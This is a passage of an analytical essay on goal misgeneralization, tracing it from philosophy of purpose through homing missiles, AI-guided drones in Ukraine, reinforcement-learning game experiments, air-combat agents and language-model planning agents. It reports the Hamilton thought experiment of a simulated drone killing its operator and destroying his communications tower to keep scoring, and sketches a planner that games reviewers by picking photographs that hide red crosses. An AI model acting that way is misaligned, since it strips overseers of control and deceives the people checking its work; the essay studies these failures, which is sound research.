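The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every part of this argument in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). For example, he pointed out that on the paper's definition a static object shows "behavior" if the things around it move. He was right, but this doesn't undermine the torpedo argument, because the static object supplies no energy and its behavior is at most passive. He also raised a more serious objection, that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The paper's account of feedback is open to this objection because it refers to an error relative to a goal, and it seems one must know the goal before measuring the error.

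Rosenblueth and Wiener answered in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, also in 1950. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports their point that a person could design a weapon which, contrary to the designer's intentions, was organised to kill innocent victims. In their view, a machine's goal could differ from the one its maker intended.

If a machine's design is known, we can also answer Taylor directly. An engineer can find the signal that drives the machine's corrections and work out what would bring it to zero. In the torpedo, the signal is zero when the noise is straight ahead, and the engineer can establish this without knowing what the makers hoped to sink.

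Later philosophers tried to define goal-directedness without referring to a system's internal wiring. On what Ernest Nagel called the system-property view, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome if its behaviour is plastic and persistent. In Tugby's summary, *plastic* means that it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* means that it compensates for disturbances along the way. Nagel added a further condition to exclude cases such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, as Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes such theories as perhaps the dominant account of goal-directedness. A homing missile easily meets these conditions, although a hand-programmed one fails Butlin's history test.

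The system-property view has difficulty with systems that do not reach their goals. Israel Scheffler's example was a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching fits the goal of catching a mouse, but it fits other goals too. Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared does not settle which goal it has, because, as Scheffler observed, the cat would also go after a bowl of cream. Tugby reviews several repairs to the view and finds counterexamples to the most obvious ones. He suggests that philosophers consider whether goal-directedness is a real property of some systems that cannot be reduced to facts about what they would do. Even if it is, we would still need to find out which goal a particular system has.

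### Aircraft or heat?

Suppose a simple heat-seeking missile steers towards the hottest spot in its view. A pilot drops a flare, and the missile turns away from the aircraft and hits the flare, correcting for wind and the flare's fall. The missile steers very well, but it is unclear whether its goal was to hit the aircraft, in which case it failed, or to hit the hottest spot, in which case it succeeded.

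Someone who answers "aircraft" can treat the flare as interference. Tugby discusses a similar case, Douglas Ehring's bird of prey, which aims to kill but regularly only wounds. In one version, the prey's shadows disorientate the bird, but the bird's goal is still to kill. However, the bird's aim is stipulated in the example, and nothing inside this missile corresponds to it. If anything that misleads the missile counts as interference, no flight could be evidence that its goal was something other than aircraft.

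Describing the missile's target as "heat" predicts more of its behaviour than describing it as "aircraft". It correctly predicts that the missile will chase an aircraft, turn towards a flare, and not follow a glider with no engine. Heat is also the signal that drives the steering.

The closest biological parallel to the flare is Larry Wright's plankton example, which Okasha examines. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. Wright held that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which one can test with artificial lamps, while its function is to keep them supplied with oxygen. Okasha says the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but he accepts that a behaviour's function can be something that merely accompanies its goal. A flare similarly shows that the missile's goal is heat, although its function is to destroy aircraft.

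A heat-seeking missile that follows a flare closely resembles a case of goal misgeneralization. The missile still tracks competently, but it tracks heat, which leads it to the aircraft only until the enemy releases flares. The difference is that the missile didn't learn to track heat through training. Its engineers chose heat as a proxy for aircraft, knowing it was one, because they could build a sensor for it. They could have listed flares among the missile's weaknesses before the first launch.

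Written rules are less distinct from learned ones when engineers use tests to choose among them. Suppose a manufacturer writes 50 steering rules, tries them all on a range where every target has a hot exhaust, and keeps the one that hits most often. The manufacturer has selected a rule by its results on a limited set of trials, much as training selects weights. If that rule responds to exhaust and nobody noticed, the mistake has the same origin as goal misgeneralization, which it would not have if someone had knowingly chosen a single rule that responds to exhaust.

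### When the appearance is learned

Now suppose the engineers replace the heat sensor with a camera and a network trained on video clips correctly labelled "aircraft" or "no aircraft". Every aircraft in the clips has its engines at full power, and the network learns to respond to the bright exhaust. The guidance rule stays the same. The table compares this missile with the original and with a third whose network happened to learn the shape of the aircraft.

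| Invented seeker | Powered aircraft | Flare | Aircraft with engines off | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-spot sensor | Follows it | Follows it | Ignores it | Engineers wrote it |
| Network that learned exhaust | Follows it | Follows it | Ignores it | Training |
| Network that learned shape | Follows it | Ignores it | Follows it | Training |

The first two missiles fly the same way, so a pilot would have no reason to distinguish them, but their makers would. Nobody decided that the second missile should follow exhaust, and its specification may use the word "aircraft" throughout. The same clips could also have produced the third missile, so the makers must run trials that separate exhaust from shape to find out which one they have.

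The network that learned exhaust makes errors because it relies on the wrong cue, as the netting recogniser does, and in a homing weapon such errors matter more than scattered ones. Suppose a recogniser checks the target in 11 frames during the approach and the weapon goes by the majority. If each frame has an independent 20 per cent chance of a wrong label, the majority is wrong only about 1.2 per cent of the time. Real frames resemble one another, so the benefit would be smaller, but scattered errors still tend to cancel out, and a closer view should reduce them further. But the invented netting recogniser mislabels a netted ambulance in 98 per cent of frames, so the majority is almost certain to be wrong, and the net becomes clearer as the drone approaches.

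### Lock-on in Ukraine

Drones with learned visual guidance have become common in Ukraine within about two years. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine put under contract in 2024 definitely used AI guidance, and that autonomous flight covered the last 100 to 1,000 metres. According to Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter, AI targeting spread on a large scale in 2025 among small short-range attack drones and in 2026 among longer-range fixed-wing drones. In September 2026, a defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

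Armies want homing guidance mainly because of radio jamming. A remotely piloted drone usually crashes if it loses its signal just before impact, but one that has locked onto its target can finish the attack alone. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026), relaying a report by BFBS Forces News, describes software that locks onto vehicles or people in the last several hundred metres and holds the lock under heavy jamming.

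Published accounts seldom specify which parts are learned. Those of The Fourth Law's module are a partial exception, since they describe a neural network that draws outlines. For the P1-Sun Long, a quadcopter that intercepts Shahed-type attack drones, StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026) says that the makers based the guidance on more than 10,000 videos of other drones intercepting Shaheds. It does not say whether the software learned from these videos only to recognise a Shahed or also how to steer towards one. Because the videos show interceptions, they may also include few examples of an interceptor heading for the wrong object, which would make a misleading cue hard to find in them.

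In most of these systems, a person picks the target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard listed the current capabilities as automatic tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and vision-based locking, and called this "task-level autonomy". CSIS likewise found that the systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. More recent descriptions give the software a larger role. Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). According to Janes's reference work on unmanned aircraft, the Hornet's optical system can detect, track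 and engage targets autonomously. Neither description makes clear how often a person confirms the target first.

Having a person choose the target does not fully remove the ambiguity. Suppose a pilot draws a box around a launcher parked under a net, and the launcher then drives out while the net stays behind. The pilot meant the launcher, but the box contained both, and the tracker may stay with the net because the net still matches most of the stored picture. This is the same problem as with Scheffler's cat, since everything before the launcher drives out fits either target.

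There is little public evidence about trackers locking onto the wrong target, and none of the reports cited here gives a failure rate. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) mentions reported glitches in the lock-on mode of Russia's Lancet-3 drones in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage published in January 2024, one of these drones locked onto an armoured vehicle, diverted at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and had trouble with moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground.

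The pilot's complaint sounds like a capability failure, because the software handles moving targets poorly in general. The Lancet case is harder to interpret. The drone's tracker may have lost the vehicle and switched to whatever was nearest, or its stored description of the target may have picked up some of the background. Alternatively, its recognition software may consistently respond more strongly to some feature of rubble, such as broken outlines, which would be a wrong-cue error. To tell these apart, an investigator would need data from many approaches to vehicles near rubble and near other clutter, to see whether the drones went to the rubble more often than chance would explain.

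The Lancet's direct hit on the debris is very weak evidence of a wrong goal, because a homing weapon's guidance rule steers it accurately toward any tracked point, including one the tracker settled on by accident. Skilled pursuit of the wrong object is a reason to suspect a wrong goal in a game-playing agent.

### A goal with a blank in it

A possible intermediate position for weapons like these is that the homing loop has a goal that its designers fixed, and only the learned recognition inside the loop can generalize wrongly.

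The position correctly places the fault in the recogniser rather than the guidance code. If the army replaced the drone's hypothetical netting recogniser with one that identifies launchers correctly, the drone would fly to launchers with no other change. Rewriting the guidance code in response to the strikes on ambulances would not fix the problem.

The position is less convincing on what the designers fixed. A hand-written guidance rule specifies only that the drone should reach the tracked point, so a pilot or a learned recogniser must choose the target. If a pilot chooses, the position holds well, and the learned part can go wrong only by losing the target the pilot chose. If the recogniser chooses and no person checks its choice, its training has in effect supplied half of the drone's goal. The designers intended the drone to target launchers, but Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark about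 the misdirected weapon implies that a machine does not acquire a goal just because its designers intended it.

Of the two goals "reach nets" and "reach launchers", only the first predicts the hypothetical drone's flights, because its software applies the label "launcher" to nets in every photograph the army could show it. A defender could reply that the goal is still to reach launchers and that the drone has a false belief about where they are. That distinction would be natural for a person, because we could show them a bare launcher and an ambulance and explain the mistake. The drone has no other source of information about launchers that it could use to check the label.

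One can reasonably say that the complete drone pursues the wrong goal while the recogniser inside it relies on the wrong cue. The drone's behaviour can fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization if the drone is treated as a single system with learned parts and could quickly be tuned to find launchers. It does not fit Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the drone did not learn to act from reward.

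The intermediate position applies only when the part that recognises is separate from the part that steers, so that an engineer can swap one and keep the other. If the P1-Sun Long's makers used their videos only to train recognition, their interceptor has this separation. If a single network learned to turn pixels into steering commands, it may have no separate recogniser to replace.

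## Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A controller trained by reinforcement learning learns to steer as well as to recognize targets. The hypothetical netting controller is rewarded for reaching launchers in a simulator where every launcher carries a net. Suppose the simulator also contains anti-aircraft guns. A hit ends the flight and any chance of further reward, so the controller learns to dip behind ridges and swerve away from gunfire. In the field, it uses these skills to reach netted ambulances, flying past launchers without nets on the way.

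The invented controller passes most of the tests for having a goal. It passes Butlin's history test because training reinforced detours around guns, which earn nothing at first, for the rewards they led to later. The comparison of agents with devices favours an agent, because the short description "It is trying to reach nets" predicts a long series of turns. MacDermott and colleagues' prediction test gives a clearer result than it did for the recogniser, because reaching a net is an outcome in the world that the drone's moves affect. The controller fails Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test once engineers freeze its weights, and its flights alone cannot show whether it passes the inner-search test.

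The drone could use the same dips and swerves to reach launchers, so its flying skill does not depend on its destination. The controller therefore fits Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. It also fits Shah and colleagues' definition if a little extra training would make it fly to bare launchers.

### The first experiments

Langosco and colleagues deliberately produced this pattern in simple video games. Their agents were neural networks that received only the screen's pixels. A program generated varied training levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

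In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only points available. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as skilfully as before. It still collected the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident, so the coin had some influence.

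Agents went for the coin much more reliably when it lay in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, and a higher percentage helped further.

An agent also learned to rely on position in a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small area around the corner during training helped, but agents kept relying on position until the area was quite large. Agents may therefore learn less from small variations than from a few clear exceptions, although the two games differ in other ways.

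In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it couldn't use position as a clue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The agent had learned the wrong goal only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things.

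In keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a level trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying. The proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the reward, and the agent kept pursuing it when it no longer helped.

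An agent's own estimates of value can mislead an engineer looking for such faults. The agents in these games had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward each situation would bring. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value to the position just in front of the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall every time it reached it (n = 114). The critic had learned something like "reach the wall" and the actor "move right", so an engineer relying on the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

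### Colour, shape and chance

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and found a more specific cause for the maze result than a general preference for colour over shape. A screen produces yellow by combining red and green light, and the agent receives the red and green values as separate grids of numbers. An agent can learn to find a yellow line from either grid alone, and both methods work equally well in training.

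The two methods lead to different choices later. On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red numbers, so an agent that relies on them goes to a yellow gem instead. An agent that relies on the green numbers can detect both objects and may choose the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found both preferences among competent agents whose training differed only in its random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. The colour explanation is incomplete, since an agent's choice between a green line and a red one accounted for only 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

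Some preferences were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Similarly, if an army retrained the hypothetical controller with a new seed, the drone could fly just as well but choose different vehicles.

### Goals left over from earlier training

These experiments each trained agents on a single task. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one goal and then another. In each stage, an agent spent 3 million steps learning to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. They trained 298 agents and gave each one 276 pairs of objects to choose between, with 100 runs per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that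 no agent had been trained to reach.

Training had not determined how an agent should choose between two such objects, so the choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

A difference of 2 between the scores means the agent chooses A about 88 per cent of the time. The formula can hold only if the agent's preferences are consistent. If it usually chose crosses over rings and rings over diamonds, but diamonds over crosses, no set of scores would fit. Among the 108 agents trained without distractors, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

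This is stronger evidence of goals than a single surprising choice, because a short list of scores predicts many choices that the researchers had not used to set the scores. The study also found that an agent trained to reach one object and then another still valued features of the first, even if the second had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

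Brown and Young explain much of this with a model that uses ten numbers per agent, one for each colour and shape, although the agents' networks had 4.8 million parameters. In a simplified version, each stage of training raises the combined value of the goal's features to a fixed level and does not change the values of other features. The full model, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two stages.

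Suppose the simplified version is applied to the invented controller with a fixed level of 4, and the first stage of training gave nets a value of 4 and the shape of a launcher a value of 0. The army discovers the fault and retrains the drone in a simulator that contains only bare launchers. The value of the launcher's shape rises to 4, and since doing nothing has a value of 0, the drone now reaches a lone launcher about 98 per cent of the time. But the value of nets is still 4, because nothing in the new simulator lowered it. In the field, a drone that encounters both a bare launcher and a netted ambulance is equally likely to fly to either. Adding netted ambulances to the simulator as distractors would help, because the drone would then lose reward by flying to them.

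The numbers in this example are invented, and no one has shown that the model holds outside small mazes. All 298 agents had the same type of network and training algorithm, and each had only one random seed. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full one, so order explains only a small part of the agents' preferences.

These agents generally favoured shape over colour, the reverse of the 2022 maze result. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network, while the 2023 study traced the earlier preference for colour largely to how images store colours. On this evidence, there is no general rule for predicting whether a military drone will follow a vehicle's colour or its shape.

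### What trained the air-combat agents

The best publicly documented military controllers are software pilots. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against one another, some using hand-written rules. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, PHANG-MAN. It came second and beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by five fights to none.

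The contest's simulator rewarded damage. A plane damaged its opponent by keeping it within a narrow cone in front of its nose at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet, and the damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

or 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. A beginner almost never gets into this position, so an agent trained on damage alone might never receive a reward to learn from. The team therefore added rewards for useful steps along the way, a method called reward shaping.

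PHANG-MAN had three manoeuvring policies, each with its own reward. One earned reward for getting behind its opponent and closing in. The other two earned it for pointing at the opponent from any direction and holding a firing position, so they learned to attack head-on as well. All three lost reward for flying too low. The team then froze the policies' weights and trained a fourth network to choose among them ten times a second. This selector's reward closely followed the contest's damage score, with smaller terms for pointing at the opponent and staying high enough.

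Pope and colleagues thus put proxies into the reward deliberately, and these seem to have helped. Without the pointing and height terms in its reward, the selector won 91 more fights than it lost over 300 test fights. Two later versions with these terms and the same three policies had margins of 119 and 126, although their starting positions in training also differed slightly. The team trained PHANG-MAN against 30 different opponents and copies of itself. From the sixth version onwards, they also added random variation to the contest's starting positions to stop the agent from relying on them, which is similar to placing the coin randomly in CoinRun.

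DARPA then put learned agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A, under its Air Combat Evolution programme. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations flew their own algorithms on the jet in December 2022, against simulated adversaries and with a safety pilot on board. According to DefenseScoop (2024), this was the first time machine-learning agents had controlled a fighter's flight path. Flights continued until September 2023, when the X-62A fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. Edwards Air Force Base says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

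DARPA's announcement does not name the training method or the reward, so it does not establish that the X-62A's agents were trained by reinforcement learning. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the tests, so anything they set before one flight could change before the next.

Helsing (2025), the developer of the Gripen E's agent, Centaur, calls its training method "self-play reinforcement learning". The company's earlier announcement (Helsing, 2024) also mentions foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) and an "end-to-end approach". TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the team trained and tested Centaur on simulation data from the Gripen, then flew it against a crewed Gripen D from various starting distances, speeds and angles. In some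 runs, the team cut off command-and-control data to see how well Centaur performed without it. TWZ doesn't describe the reward or report whether the weights were frozen in flight.

| | PHANG-MAN | X-62A agents | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated F-16, 2020 | Modified F-16, 2022–2023 | Gripen E, 2025 |
| Training | Reinforcement learning | Machine learning, method not given by DARPA | Reinforcement learning through self-play |
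| Reward | Damage to the opponent, plus shaping | Not given by DARPA | Not given by TWZ |
| Information about the opponent | Exact position, speed and attitude | Data supplied directly by the opponent | The Gripen's sensors and a radar aircraft |
| Output | Control surfaces and throttle | Stick, rudder and throttle | Manoeuvres, and firing cues for the pilot |
| Known to be fixed beforehand | The three manoeuvring policies, before the selector's training | Not given by DARPA | Not given by TWZ |

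The X-62A's inputs and outputs in the table come from *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025). Search, an experimental test pilot, points out that the data from the opponent may be fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second.

Two successor programmes in the US are meant to close this gap. According to Search, DARPA's AI Reinforcements will study several agents fighting together with incomplete information, and the Air Force's VENOM will build its agents' inputs from the sensors of ordinary F-16s. In Europe, Airbus (2026) said in March that it was preparing two uncrewed Valkyrie combat aircraft to fly later in the year with its own mission system, MARS. Such a system can fly an aircraft without reinforcement learning, so the planned flights alone are not evidence that more controllers trained this way are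 coming into use.

### Plausible, but not demonstrated

These accounts make goal misgeneralization in air combat plausible but do not demonstrate it. DARPA says that the X-62A's live flights differed somewhat from the simulations but does not say how. If a jet turned too wide because real air behaved differently from simulated air, that would be a capability failure. Pope and colleagues found that their policies' results depended on the opponent and the starting position, but wins and losses do not show whether a losing policy flew badly or competently pursued the wrong goal.

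The same team found that running an identical network on a different type of graphics processor changed its outputs by about one part in a million. Because the agent acted 50 times a second, these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by rounding the networks' inputs and outputs. This finding also shows that small changes can matter, but it doesn't show anything about the agent's goal.

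To demonstrate goal misgeneralization, researchers would need to name a proxy in advance and test the agent where pursuing that proxy differs from pursuing the intended goal. PHANG-MAN always fought a single opponent, so "attack the enemy" and "attack the other aircraft" would have produced the same behaviour. According to TWZ, Saab has considered simulated trials of two AI-flown Gripens against two crewed aircraft. If an agent trained only in single combat entered such a fight and skilfully pursued whichever aircraft was nearest, including its partner, that would be good evidence of goal misgeneralization, provided that the agent's input allowed it to tell friend from enemy.

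### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

An agent can also do the wrong thing because its designers rewarded the wrong thing, which is called reward misspecification. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization by how well the agent scores on the reward it was trained on. An agent with a misspecified reward scores highly while behaving in an unintended way, whereas an agent that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly.

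In a white paper on military AI from about 2018, the digital-rights group EFF gives two examples of misspecification in which the agent did well by the reward it had. A simulated speedboat circled to collect bonus points instead of finishing its race. In another game, an agent learned to kill its own character to stay on the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second.

The best-known military story of this kind is a thought experiment that was reported as a real test. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference about a simulated drone. In the story, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. The drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it. News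 outlets reported that the Air Force had run this test, and Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

This thought experiment concerns a badly chosen reward and is not evidence about how any real drone behaves. The reward counts destroyed sites but leaves out the operator's authority, so each of the drone's actions raises its score. The penalty covers one way of silencing the operator but not another.

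The story would illustrate goal misgeneralization if the reward were correct and the drone learned the wrong goal. Suppose the reward counts only strikes that the operator has approved and heavily penalises all others. In training, the operator approves every strike on a missile site and refuses every other strike, so a drone that ignores the operator and attacks only missile sites would earn full reward. In the field, the operator refuses a strike on a missile site next to a hospital, and the drone attacks anyway, which the same reward penalises.

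Two drones can make the same flight for different reasons. The hypothetical netting controller flies to ambulances even though the army rewarded it only for reaching launchers, so its goal has misgeneralized. If a programmer had mistakenly written the simulator to reward reaching any vehicle under a net, the drone would fly to the same ambulances and receive full reward, and the fault would be in the reward. The army would fix this second drone by correcting the code, but the first would need more varied training, such as launchers without nets and nets without launchers.

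Reward shaping makes the two failures harder to tell apart. If PHANG-MAN's tail-chasing policy stayed behind an opponent without ever firing, it would win no fights but would still earn some of the reward its designers specified. A similar difficulty arises with safety. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the agent that beat a human pilot in all five simulated fights had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. If such an agent flew dangerously close to a real jet, one would first need to check whether its reward had ever penalised doing so.

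### Short fights, few controls, frozen weights

One might object that a dogfighting agent has little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal. An AlphaDogfight match lasted at most 300 seconds, the agent could move only the aircraft's controls, and its manoeuvring policies stopped learning once the team froze them. The simulator also gave it the exact position of its only opponent. Such an agent cannot choose among vehicles and has no time to carry out a long plan.

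The game experiments show that none of these limits prevents goal misgeneralization. The maze agents could only move in four directions, and in the simplified maze a trained agent needed about four steps to reach an object. The agents also did not learn during their tests. Frozen weights make a wrong goal harder to correct, because the agent cannot learn from the low reward it gets in the new setting. Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent eventually stopped cutting down every tree, but only because it was still learning.

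Training on short games can also cause goal misgeneralization. In another game by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which each destroy one monster on contact. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step games had little reason to learn when to stop collecting shields. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games played almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

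A dogfight simulator that stops as soon as one side loses leaves a similar gap. The agent is never trained on the minutes after a victory, when a pilot might need to leave a damaged enemy alone or let a civilian aircraft pass. Its training does not determine what it will do then, though it will still be able to fly very well.

The objection is stronger when applied to the amount of harm. Langosco and colleagues worry about goal misgeneralization because a capable agent can reach very bad outcomes, and a less capable agent can reach fewer of them. Centaur cued the pilot to fire but left the decision to the pilot. The hand-designed safety layer tested on the X-62A can keep a jet within set limits whatever goal its agent pursues, but it would not stop the agent from chasing the wrong aircraft within those limits.

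The limits on what the agent perceives are the most likely to disappear. An agent that receives the exact position of a single enemy cannot mistake a net for a launcher, because it receives no images and has no other target to choose. Agents that use real sensors and face several aircraft at once, as planned in the two US successor programmes, will have to identify the enemy, and they may learn to do so from a misleading cue.

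## Planning agents built on language models

The hypothetical netting controller got its objective entirely from training. A planning agent built on a language model also receives an objective in words each time someone uses it. It can therefore depart from its instructed goal, and it can also retain a goal it learned in training.

### From an order to a target list

In practice, as Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, describe it, an agent is a language model with access to tools, such as databases, sensors and other software. A person supplies the task, answers questions about it and authorises the actions that need approval. The invented planning agent might work like this:

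1. An officer writes "Find the enemy's missile launchers in the northern district and list them for review." The order goes into the prompt, along with standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
2. The model writes a plan: look at satellite images of the roads, send a drone to anything suspicious, list what the drone confirms.
3. It writes a request for images of one road. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the reply to the text, which is that cloud covers the road.
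4. The model processes the longer text, revises the plan and requests radar images instead.
5. After dozens of such rounds it drafts a target list, and the officer approves or rejects each entry.

The model's weights stay the same and only the text changes, which Miehling and colleagues call contextual adaptation. This lets the planner adapt in a way the frozen netting recogniser cannot. If it reads that drones scare the launchers away, it can switch to satellites. Miehling and colleagues' definition of agency builds on Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, and it requires autonomy only in how a system pursues a goal it is given. The definition also requires a system to model the outcomes of its actions. They are more cautious about this condition because they credit language models only with correlations between prompts and responses.

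### The goal in the prompt and the goal in the weights

An officer can read a planning agent's stated goal, such as "find the enemy's missile launchers", and change it to "find fuel depots" the next morning without retraining anything. Training also leaves dispositions in the model's weights, such as a tendency to stop searching early or to treat a camouflage net as a sign of something worth reporting. The officer cannot read these dispositions, and they may persist regardless of the order.

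Only the planner's learned dispositions can misgeneralize, because the planner did not learn the order from examples. The order can still be vague or mistaken, and the planner can ignore it or lose track of it. Goal misgeneralization would be a learned tendency that produced the ordered result in training but competently produces a different one in the field.

This makes a planner harder to diagnose than a controller. If the planner's target list includes many ambulances, the cause could be a badly worded order, a faulty recogniser among its tools, or a learned goal that competes with the order.

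### A planner that satisfies its score

In the earlier version of the invented example, the planner built its searches around nets because every successful search in training had ended at one. It might instead have learned how to get its entries approved.

Suppose the army trains the planner in a simulated district. For each site on its list the planner submits a photograph, and a reviewer marks the site "confirmed" or "rejected". The reviewer confirms a vehicle if the photograph shows it under a net with no red cross visible, and rejects everything else. In the simulator this is always correct, so a planner that seeks launchers, one that seeks nets and one that seeks confirmations all get the same score. In the field their lists differ:

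| Invented site | Reviewer's mark | Planner that seeks launchers | Planner that seeks nets | Planner that seeks confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher without a net | Rejected | Lists it | Omits it | Omits it |
| Netted ambulance, markings hidden | Confirmed | Omits it | Lists it | Lists it |
| Netted ambulance, red cross visible | Rejected | Omits it | Lists it | Omits it |

The two faulty planners differ in the last row. The planner that seeks confirmations could also choose the photograph, which the recogniser cannot do. If one angle shows the red cross and another hides it, choosing the second gets the ambulance confirmed.

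*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a formal version of the problem. Its example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports do not measure sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it directly, just as a reviewer who has only a photograph cannot see what lies under a net. Because the developers' feedback can depend only on what they observe, the system may learn to give the answer that an evaluator would accept instead of its own best estimate. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. It does not show that a dishonest system is likely.

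The planner that seeks confirmations could submit the same list whether or not it has misgeneralized its goal. The difference depends on what its reward was. If the army's score counted confirmations, the planner still scores highly when it gets ambulances confirmed, so by Langosco and colleagues' distinction the fault is in the reward. If the simulator instead scored each entry against its record of where the launchers were, confirmations only accompanied the reward. The planner's score would then drop sharply in the field, which is characteristic of goal misgeneralization.

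*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback can reward language-model agents for appearing correct instead of completing the task. It also warns that over many steps, even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. One proposed remedy is to score each reasoning step as well as the final answer. The evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge a step on its own, and it does not show that the method detects a wrong objective pursued over a long task. In the invented example, requesting an image of a netted vehicle and then sending a drone to it are both reasonable steps, and the problem appears only in the whole pattern of what the planner looks for and leaves out.

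Shah and colleagues require that the system be capable of the intended task. This is easier to check for a planner than for the recogniser, because they count rewording a prompt as tuning. If adding "launchers may be uncovered, and ambulances may be under nets" makes the planner find launchers, it was already capable of finding them. Oddly, this means the fault that one sentence corrects best fits their definition, although an officer might just as well blame the first order for being incomplete.

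### How well agents keep to a stated goal

Researchers have mostly tested whether agents pursue the goal in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models use the skills they have. They defined goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its skills} - \text{random result}}$$

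where each result is an average over many runs. If random stacking produces towers of 15 centimetres on average, a model's measuring skill should allow 18, and it builds 17, it scores 2/3. A model with poor skills can still score 1 by using them fully.

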